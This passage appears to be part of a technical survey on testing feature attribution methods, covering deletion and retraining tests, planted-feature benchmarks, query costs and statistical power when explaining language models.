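An insertion test starts with every input at its baseline and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the output rise early, so a higher average output is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed RISE, use both tests. Other tests stop after the first k inputs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes two from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top k inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the probability that remains when only those k are kept.

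These tests can share the blind spot of the method they check. Take the model

f(a, b, c, d) = 0.8 × max(a, b) + 0.2c

which ignores d. All four inputs equal 1, the output is 1 and the baseline is zero. Because a and b are redundant, leave-one-out gives them both a score of 0, the same as d, while c scores 0.2. An analyst who doubts the zero for a might delete a to check. The output stays at 1, which seems to confirm the low rank, but this is the very query that produced the zero. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make the same objection to deletion tests: with two active inputs joined by OR, whichever one the test removes first looks useless.

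Running the tests to the end gives more information, but the two tests disagree about which ranking is best.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| c, a, b, d | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| c, d, a, b | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
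| a, c, d, b | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.65 | 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 |

The deletion test favours the ranking that puts both copies first, whereas the insertion test favours one that puts b last, below an input the model never uses, because b adds nothing once a is present. If the deletion test stopped after one input, it would favour the leave-one-out ranking, since removing c lowers the output to 0.8 and removing a leaves it unchanged.

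The most direct check on low scores is to delete all the low-scoring inputs together. Here, removing a, b and d lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, so at least one of the three zeros was misleading. Most deletion tests start with the highest-ranked inputs instead, but *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) includes a pixel test that emphasises finding the unimportant regions.

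### Removing inputs and training again

Deletion also produces images unlike any the network has seen, which alone may lower the output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier, a ResNet-50 network, was right on 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the damaged images still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

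The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test uses a method's scores to pick the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in every training and test image, and replaces them with the average colour. At each percentage, it trains five networks from scratch on the altered images and records their mean accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the method is supposed to be.

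Like drop-and-refit, ROAR measures what information a new model would miss rather than what the original model uses. An artificial dataset in the same work shows the difference, although Hooker and colleagues present it as evidence in ROAR's favour. Each case has 16 inputs. Four contain a weak signal that determines the label, and all 16 contain the same random noise in different proportions. Hooker and colleagues treated a ranking that puts the other 12 inputs first as the worst possible. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced a least-squares model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the four informative inputs.

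The original least-squares model gives the 12 inputs nonzero weights because it uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. A new model can do without them because the four informative inputs are enough to cancel the disturbance. ROAR correctly identifies the 12 inputs as dispensable, but its result doesn't prove that the original model ignored them.

Redundant inputs cause a related problem for ROAR (remove and retrain), since the retrained model's accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop when the last input in a redundant set is removed. Zhou and colleagues add that if the original model relies only on x₁, and a retrained model does equally well with x₂, ROAR counts the correct score for x₁ as a mistake.

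ROAR removes the inputs with high scores, so it tests low scores only indirectly. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the top pixels, removing the rest and retraining. This tests more directly whether the low-ranked pixels were dispensable, but it showed little difference between the methods, which is unsurprising because a network can learn so much from a random tenth of the pixels.

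### When blurring a map improves its score

In ROAR's first results, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Removing the pixels chosen by two other methods, which take the mean square or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered it far more than random removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar difference between methods on small images, where accuracy held until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had been removed. It also reports that smoothing the map from one of the better methods made its result as good as the best.

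Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied the effect of smoothing. They first compared two kinds of removal that ignore the model. When they erased half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they erased half as one random rectangle. A scattered pixel is easy to reconstruct from its neighbours, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

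Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant that changes how pixels are removed so that the shape of the removed area doesn't reveal the answer. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the noisy-copy methods tend to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' success may therefore come from the shape of their maps. Song and colleagues still consider the tests useful, but advise researchers to report each map's smoothness beside its score. Their evidence comes from images, and results may differ for text.

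### Planting a feature the model has to use

Removal tests never establish which inputs the model used. Researchers can come closer to knowing by adding a feature to the training data themselves, but the model may ignore it. In one earlier test, the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird, and a correct explanation was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset and found that it could also classify the photographs accurately from the animal alone.

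Their own design rules this out by removing the other evidence. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the two labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images that had been given one of the two labels, by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours of a stripe or adding noise to it. A network that ignored the alteration would be right only about half the time. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so those 70 must have relied almost exclusively on the alteration.

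A faithful map should put nearly 100 per cent of its total score inside the region where the alteration can occur. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put an average of 69 per cent of its score there. The region covered an average of 40 per cent of the image, so a random map would have put about 40 per cent of its score there, and SHAP's result was roughly halfway between chance and a perfect result.

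The methods often detected a watermark when it was present but did worse when its absence was the reason for the prediction, a difference that is lost when results are averaged across the two labels. LIME, which hides parts of the image, can grey out a watermark but cannot easily create one. The blank corner of an unmarked photograph can therefore score near zero even though adding a mark there would change the prediction. Using more random masks would not correct this, because the error comes from the replacement value.

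In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up tokens to film reviews and online comments and made these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token was enough to determine it. In another, the label depended on the order of two tokens, so neither token alone indicated the label. To check that the models had learned the rule, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained the tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on data without the rule.

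One measure is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find every planted token, which makes it particularly useful for finding false negatives. Some popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple rules, and details such as the baseline, or using logits instead of probabilities, could change the result considerably. For BERT, a language model from 2018, a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well.

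High accuracy shows that a trained model uses the planted feature, but the model may also use other features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) remove this doubt in *AttributionLab* by designing the network and setting its weights by hand. They know exactly what the network computes, but it is not a trained one. They treat the result as a sanity check, because a method that fails on this network may well be unreliable elsewhere.

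### Patches made to do nothing, or to be redundant

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) construct inputs for a trained image classifier without changing the classifier. They start with an image of random noise, add two small patches and automatically adjust the pixels in the patches until the patches have the desired effect.

The "null" test uses two patches, the first of which raises the score of a chosen class. The computer adjusts the second until adding or removing it doesn't change that score, whether or not the first is present, so the second should get no credit. In the saturation test, either patch alone produces the same output as both together, so both should get credit.

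The computer only makes the changes in output as small as it can, and only for these two combinations on this background, so Khakzar and colleagues' claim that their framework guarantees the null patch contributes nothing is too strong. A near-zero change is still a good enough reference for testing methods that give the patch a large score.

| Method | How it works | Credit to the null patch (lower is better) | Correlation between the two redundant patches (higher is better) |
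|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | Finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction | 0.05 | −0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | Combines activations and slopes from a late layer | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| IBA | Adds noise inside the network and keeps the smallest region that still predicts the class | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up slopes along a path | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backprop | Uses slopes, with negative signals blocked | 0.70 | 0.70 |
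| Gradient | Uses the slope at the input | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| DeepSHAP | Approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT | 1.03 | 0.22 |

Extremal Perturbation was the best method at ignoring the null patch but the worst at crediting both redundant patches. It needs only one of them to preserve the prediction, so it tends to keep one and drop the other, which is a false negative. Guided Backprop had the highest correlation, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against interpreting this as fairness, since Guided Backprop also credits patches that do nothing.

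Khakzar and colleagues describe the first column as the null patch's share of all the credit. By that description, another method, FullGrad, gave the null patch all the credit, because it scored 1.00. But they suspect FullGrad of highlighting everything, so the column may instead compare the null patch's credit with the other patch's. The second column shows whether the two patches' scores rise and fall together across images, not whether they are equal, so a method that always gave one patch nine times as much credit as the other would still get a correlation of 1.

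### Tests on language models in 2026

Most experiments so far used image classifiers or small text models from 2022 or earlier. Delaunay tested a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Companies released several such models in September and October 2026, and Delaunay examined five, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The audit included 86 cases in which planted trigger words decided the answer under a known rule.

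The OR rules, in which either of two triggers was enough, were the most likely to produce false negatives. On these rules, Shapley interaction scores recovered 57.1 to 82.1 per cent of the pairs when based on probabilities and 89.3 to 100 per cent when based on log-odds, with no extra queries. On AND rules, where both triggers were necessary, the two scales performed about equally well. The log-odds advantage on OR rules fits the earlier point that probabilities near 1 compress large effects. These results come from a single-author preprint with few cases of each kind, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

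*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a known-answer test to features that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. The test uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one edit and measures how well SHAP scores identify the features that the edit changed. The AUC was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52, close to chance, when it removed something.

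The known answers were imperfect. The output moved in the expected direction for only 77 per cent of the removals and 70 per cent of the insertions. This can't explain why results were worse for removals, because the known answers were more reliable for removals than for insertions. Removals, like missing watermarks, may be hard because the relevant feature is no longer there to be scored.

### What a miss rate applies to

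Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before any real audit. The developer trains models that are guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the method highlights that feature. If it does so for all of 59 separately trained models, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the method's true miss rate is below 5 per cent, because a method that missed 5 per cent of the time would have only a 4.8 per cent chance of succeeding on all 59.

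That figure applies only to features of the same kind, in models trained the same way, with the same baseline and the same definition of a miss. In the bird photographs, the results differed between watermarks and colour shifts, and between present and absent marks, even though the networks and methods were the same.

Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels so that only the planted feature could predict them. This makes the right answer certain, but it also makes the test easier, because no other part of the image carries the same information. A method that changes one input at a time could always pass such a test and still miss a real feature whose information is repeated in another input. A developer who expects redundancy in the real data should therefore plant two marks, either of which is enough to predict the label. The network might learn only one of them, so the developer also has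 to test it on images with each mark alone and confirm that it gets both kinds right before counting a low score as the method's error.

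## How many model queries a reliable ranking needs

Removing inputs in pairs exposes redundancy that single removals miss, but it takes many more queries. The table gives the counts for d inputs.

| Method | Queries | With 20 inputs | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 21 | 1,001 |
| All pairs, in addition | d(d − 1)/2 | 190 | 499,500 |
| Morris's method, r = 10 paths | r(d + 1) | 210 | 10,010 |
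| Sobol' indices, N = 1,000 cases | N(d + 2) | 22,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Shapley values, m = 100 sampled orders | m(d − 1) + 2 | 1,902 | 99,902 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| LIME or RISE, M = 1,000 random masks | M | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A pair needs only one extra query, the one with both inputs missing, because the second difference reuses the outputs from leave-one-out. For Sobol' indices, the analyst queries the model on N random cases, on N more that supply replacement values, and then, for each input, on the first N cases with only that input replaced. Sampled Shapley values use m random orders instead of every possible order. With a fixed baseline, all orders share the same first and last queries, which explains the 2 in the formula.

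An occlusion map takes one query for each position of the square. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, so the map takes 625 queries, plus one for the uncovered image. Covering every pair of positions would take another 195,000 queries.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), removing each token once takes 1,001 queries, and testing all pairs takes 499,500 more. At one query per second, the single removals take 17 minutes and the pairs take nearly six days. Neither count includes the queries an analyst would need to test a grid of replacement values and rule out every change to an input.

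### How too few queries hide an input

Moving the 32-pixel square in steps of 32 instead of 8 reduces the number of queries needed for the map from 625 to 49. But an animal's eye may then lie across the boundary between two positions, so no square covers all of it. If the classifier can recognise half an eye, every square near the eye scores low.

Random sampling can miss an input in a similar way. For example, suppose a model outputs the maximum of ten inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. An input gets credit only in the orders where it comes first, which is a tenth of them. With ten sampled orders, each input has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of never coming first, so on average three or four of the ten score zero. Reducing each input's chance to 1 per cent takes 44 orders.

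Morris's method has the same weakness when an input matters in only a small region. If 5 per cent of random moves reveal its effect, ten paths miss it 60 per cent of the time, and the analyst needs 59 paths to get the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

Masks can also remove too few inputs. Suppose two inputs are redundant and each mask removes each input independently with a probability of 10 per cent. Only 1 per cent of masks remove both, so there is a 55 per cent chance that none of 60 masks will. If each mask removes half of the inputs, about a quarter of masks remove both, but the remaining text or image may be too damaged for the output to be informative.

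Repeating the whole procedure with new random draws shows how much of a ranking is due to chance. An input that scores zero in one run and high in the next needs more queries. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because leave-one-out scores redundant inputs zero every time. More queries also don't make different methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

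### Models that give a different answer each time

So far the outputs have been exact, but a language model usually samples its words at random from the probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, so comparing one response before a change to the prompt with one after it shows little about the change's effect.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to rate each application from 0 to 1, and repeated ratings of the same application have a standard deviation σ of 0.2. An analyst wants to detect a shift δ of 0.05 in the average rating after removing a sentence. The number of responses needed for each version of the prompt is about

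n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 ≈ 250

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, so a sentence with no effect would appear to have one 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05. Detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many responses.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 250,000 responses at 250 per version. The analyst can cut this total nearly in half by sampling the original prompt so heavily that its average is almost exact, since each altered prompt then needs only about 125 responses. But if none of the 1,000 tokens mattered, a test with a 5 per cent threshold would flag about 50 of them. Dividing the threshold by the number of tokens prevents most of these false alarms, but raises the requirement from 250 to about 770 responses per version.

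Ranking inputs can take more responses than detecting their effects. If removing one sentence lowers the rating by 0.10 and removing another lowers it by 0.08, the analyst needs about 1,570 responses for each removal to tell which sentence matters more.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole sets of responses rather than average ratings. They replace a word with near-synonyms and sample responses to the original and altered prompts, 40 for each in their code. They then convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the two sets. Finally, they shuffle the responses between the sets 500 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

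In Rauba and colleagues' medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and they conclude that this confirms the model's stability. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a test with too few responses can miss a real effect. In the lender's case, 40 responses per version would detect a shift of 0.05 only 20 per cent of the time. Rauba and colleagues' test uses a different measure, so its power will differ, but it can miss effects for the same reason. They also found that the correlation between the word rankings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when they used few responses and settled as they collected more.

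Their scores can also be low because they average the p-values of a word's synonyms, which can hide one strong result. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.6 average to 0.37. Another reason is that synonyms are deliberately small changes. Replacing "defendant" with "accused" could leave the responses unchanged even if the responses depend entirely on the person being on trial.

### Showing that a change is negligible

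A non-significant result is compatible with no change, but it may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose the lender's average rating falls by 0.04 in a test with 40 responses per version. The p-value is about 0.37, far from significant. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from −0.03 to 0.11, so the true fall could be zero or more than twice the 0.05 that the analyst cares about.

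An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is large and asks whether the data rule that out:

1. Before collecting any responses, choose a tolerance, the largest change that would not matter.
2. Sample responses to both versions and calculate the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between their averages.
3. Conclude that the change is negligible only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance on both sides of zero.

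If the true change is at least as large as the tolerance, this procedure wrongly calls it negligible at most 5 per cent of the time. It uses a 90 per cent interval because the error can occur at only one end at a time.

With 40 responses per version, the interval extends 0.074 on each side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero could not show that the true difference is within a tolerance of 0.05. With about 275 responses per version, an input that has no effect passes the test 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the same pass rate with a tolerance of 0.02 would require about 1,700 responses per version.

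The conclusion applies only to the change and the measure the analyst tested. If removing a sentence raised half the ratings and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average would stay the same and the sentence would appear unimportant.

### Token probabilities or text alone

Some services return the probability of each token in an answer that the analyst submits. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer in one query, without sampling noise. Other services return only text, so the analyst has to sample many responses and count how often the answer appears.

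Suppose removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.80 to 0.75. If the model returns token probabilities, two queries are enough to measure this drop, one with the sentence and one without. If it returns only text, detecting the drop takes about 1,100 responses to each version of the prompt, at a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

"Black box" can mean that a method needs only a model's text output, or that it also needs token probabilities. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a method that requires token probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for text-only access and calls methods that need token probabilities "gray-box".

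### Grouping and screening

The simplest way to save queries is to remove inputs in groups. If a 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, testing the sentences takes 51 queries. Testing each token in the five highest-scoring sentences takes 100 more, for a total of 151 instead of the 1,001 needed to test every token. Grouping can also reveal redundancy, but only if all the copies are in the same group. It misses a sentence in which one word raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount.

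When only one token matters, repeated halving is even faster. The analyst removes half the tokens, sees whether the output changes, and continues with the half that must contain the important token. Ten steps are enough for 1,000 tokens. But if two redundant tokens are in different halves, removing either half has no effect, and the search ends at an arbitrary token.

Screening applies a method that needs few queries to every input, then a method that needs many to the inputs that rank highest. Applying Morris's method to 1,000 inputs and then computing Sobol' indices for the top 20 takes about 32,000 queries, compared with about a million for computing Sobol' indices for all 1,000. As with attribution patching, checking only the top-ranked inputs misses any input that the first stage ranked too low.

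A lenient cut-off reduces this risk, and so does using part of the second budget to test a random sample of the discarded inputs. If 20 of the 980 discarded inputs matter, a sample of 50 has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding one would show that the screening was too strict.

*AttriBoT* (2024) combines several ways to speed up leave-one-out on the sources in a language model's context, such as retrieved passages. It stores the computation for text that several queries share, which saves time without changing the scores. It also tests groups of sources first, then individual sources in the groups it keeps, and uses a smaller model in place of the large one. Keeping fewer groups or using a smaller model makes the method faster but less accurate.

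### Sparse regression on random masks

If only a few inputs matter and their effects add up, random masks can find them in fewer queries than there are inputs. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this idea to attribute a language model's statements to sources in its context. Each random mask removes some sources, and one query per mask gives the log-odds of the original response. A Lasso regression then gives each source a weight. Lasso penalises the total size of the weights, so many become exactly zero.

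*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this can work with fewer masks than sources because a language model often relies on only a small subset of them. The ContextCite paper checked this on two datasets, using 1,000 examples from each and responses from Llama-3-8B. It counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. That test misses redundant sources, such as two passages that give the same date, so the model may seem to rely on fewer sources than it does.

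The regression handles a redundant pair better than leave-one-out does. If a mask keeps each input half of the time, each input of a two-input OR gets a coefficient of ½. But with k copies, the coefficient is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, or about 0.06 for five copies and 0.002 for ten, because a copy changes the output only when the mask removes all the others.

The Lasso penalty can reduce these small coefficients to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* sets the penalty to 0.01 in scikit-learn's Lasso. With unscaled masks of ones and zeros that keep each input half the time, this penalty lowers every coefficient by about 0.04 and sets any smaller one to zero. Six copies would each have a coefficient of 0.03, so all six would score zero, even though removing them together would eliminate the output.

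A regression without interaction terms also gives both inputs of XOR a coefficient of zero, however many masks the analyst uses. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for interactions directly. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of inputs. Let s be −1 for an input that the mask keeps and +1 for one that it removes. Then

OR = ¾ − ¼sₐ − ¼s_b − ¼sₐs_b

XOR = ½ − ½sₐs_b

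The term with both s's represents the interaction. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible terms. SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large and uses an algorithm that can find those without testing every set of inputs.

According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with only about 20 for an earlier framework for interaction scores. But SPEX's designers report that their original algorithm failed on every problem they considered. They modified it heavily and left the theoretical analysis for later, so an analyst can't yet be sure that an interaction missing from the results is also missing from the model.

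ProxySPEX uses about a tenth as many queries as SPEX. It fits decision trees to the outputs for masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. To save queries, it assumes that a large interaction comes with effects from the smaller sets of inputs within it. XOR breaks this assumption because neither input has any effect on average. If an algorithm chooses one split at a time, splitting on either input first doesn't improve the fit.

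### Querying a smaller model instead

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries a closed model only once, to get its answer. A small open model then calculates how probable that answer is under each masked prompt, and a regression like LIME's turns the results into importance scores. This works even if the closed model returns only text, because the token probabilities come from the small model.

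They compared their method with gSMILE, which sends every masked prompt to the closed model, on 50 exam questions with 60 masks each. For each question, they labelled the five words they judged most influential. Their method, using Qwen-8B, had an average F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE using GPT-4o-mini. (F1 is 1 if the method selects exactly the labelled words and 0 if it selects none of them.) Their method's AUC was 0.56, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and gSMILE's was 0.43, slightly worse.

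These labels record which words people think should matter, not which words changed GPT-4o-mini's answers. If a person's name affects GPT-4o-mini's answers but not Qwen-8B's, the name will score near zero however many masks are used. The analyst can check for this by removing the low-scoring words together and querying GPT-4o-mini again.

Picov and Goru also tested Sparse-K, their method for choosing masks, on questions for which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. For questions with nine to eleven sentences, its F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. These results are probably optimistic, because Picov and Goru tried many settings and reported the best one for each question length, using the same questions to choose the setting and to score it. On the 24 longest questions, the best setting scored 0.69 and the next best only 0.48.

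The paper's formula for the number of masks is c × log k, where k is the number of inputs. The paper describes this growth as logarithmic, but in the best settings for four or more sentences, c equals the number of sentences. The number of masks therefore grows slightly faster than the number of sentences, and leave-one-out scales at least as well.

### Training a network to explain

Using a learned explainer moves the model queries to a training stage. Rezaee and colleagues collect prompts and responses from a language model and train a scoring network to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. They then use that network to train an explainer, ESCI, which selects the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response.

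Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries, after which it can explain a prompt without any. A text-only version of LIME takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI matches LIME's total after 20 prompts. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would take about 16 queries per prompt if the service returned token probabilities, and ESCI would match its total only after about 1,250 prompts.

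The accuracy test compares the language model's response to the selected sentences alone with its response to the prompt without them. The gap is how much better the first response preserves the original statement. The test measures this both by meaning, using a separate model that checks whether one text implies another, and by the probability of the original tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on short biographies written from lists of facts.

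| Method | Queries per prompt | Gap by meaning | Gap by token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0, after 20,000 for training | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | 0 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

ESCI scores close to LIME when Rezaee and colleagues judge by meaning, but far below it when they judge by token probability. Simple word matching, which uses no queries or training, has the largest gap by token probability. It has an advantage on this task because the biographies repeat facts from the prompt, and it would probably do much worse on responses that draw conclusions in words the prompt doesn't contain.

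ESCI never tests the language model on the prompt it is explaining, so it can miss a dependence that was rare in the training data. For example, one prompt contained a question about fuel for a car and ended with a request to explain it as if to a five-year-old. The response included the statement that the car "will run smoothly and be happy". ESCI scored the request 0, while two language models prompted to rate its importance each gave it 0.30. Those ratings could be wrong too, but running the original model again without the request would test its effect directly. Rezaee and colleagues also note that ESCI is specific to one task, and it would presumably need retraining whenever the provider changed the model.

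### Slopes and partial passes

For an analyst with access to a network's internals, ranking 1,000 inputs by slope takes far less computation than the other methods, even with a Hessian correction. However, inputs in flat regions still score near zero.

Without access to the model's internals, the analyst has to estimate the slopes from its outputs. Moving one input at a time takes d + 1 queries for d inputs. Alternatively, the analyst can move all inputs at once, each up or down at random, which takes two queries per draw regardless of the number of inputs. But every other input adds noise to each slope estimate, so the method needs many draws, which offsets the saving. If 100 inputs each have a slope of 1, a single draw estimates each slope with a standard deviation of about 10. After 100 draws, or 200 queries, the standard error is still about 1, as large as the slopes themselves.

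Wei and colleagues tried a different shortcut inside language models. They ran the full model once, then removed each piece of text from a single layer's attention and recomputed only a few of the steps that follow. This ignores how the removal would change the representations of later text. On school mathematics problems, the resulting rankings scored less than half as well as rankings from full passes for all four models tested.

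### Which steps of a chain of thought matter

Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer. Wei and colleagues' main method, AttriCoT, estimates how much each step depends on every earlier step and on each part of the question. It needs token probabilities but not access to the model's internals.

AttriCoT removes one part of the question or response at a time. A single pass through the altered text gives the probabilities of all the later parts. If the question has S parts and the response has T, then S + T passes, plus one for the original text, are enough to fill the whole table of dependencies. A question with 10 parts and a response with 100 takes 111 passes.

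Evaluating the scores takes more passes than computing them. For each part of the response, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20 per cent of the earlier parts, one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and measured the fall in log-probability. In the same example, this takes roughly 1,200 passes. With 1,000 parts in the response, attribution would take about 1,000 passes and evaluation about 100,000, because the number of evaluation passes grows with T × (S + T). They therefore merged steps to keep the number of steps at 100 or below, so their scores for long responses often describe groups of steps.

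On the school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored between 3 and 19 per cent higher than the best version of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, depending on the model. Doubling the query budget by also removing random pairs raised its score by less than 1 per cent. This small gain is weak evidence that interactions between steps are rare, because the experiment was unlikely to detect them. The doubled budget covers only about 110 of the 5,995 possible pairs among 110 parts. The linear model that AttriCoT fits also has no term for an interaction, and the evaluation examines only the highest-ranked parts.

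With its standard budget, AttriCoT's regression gives the same scores as leave-one-out. Therefore, if a chain of thought calculates a total in one step and repeats it in the next, both steps could rank near the bottom, even though the answer depends on the total.
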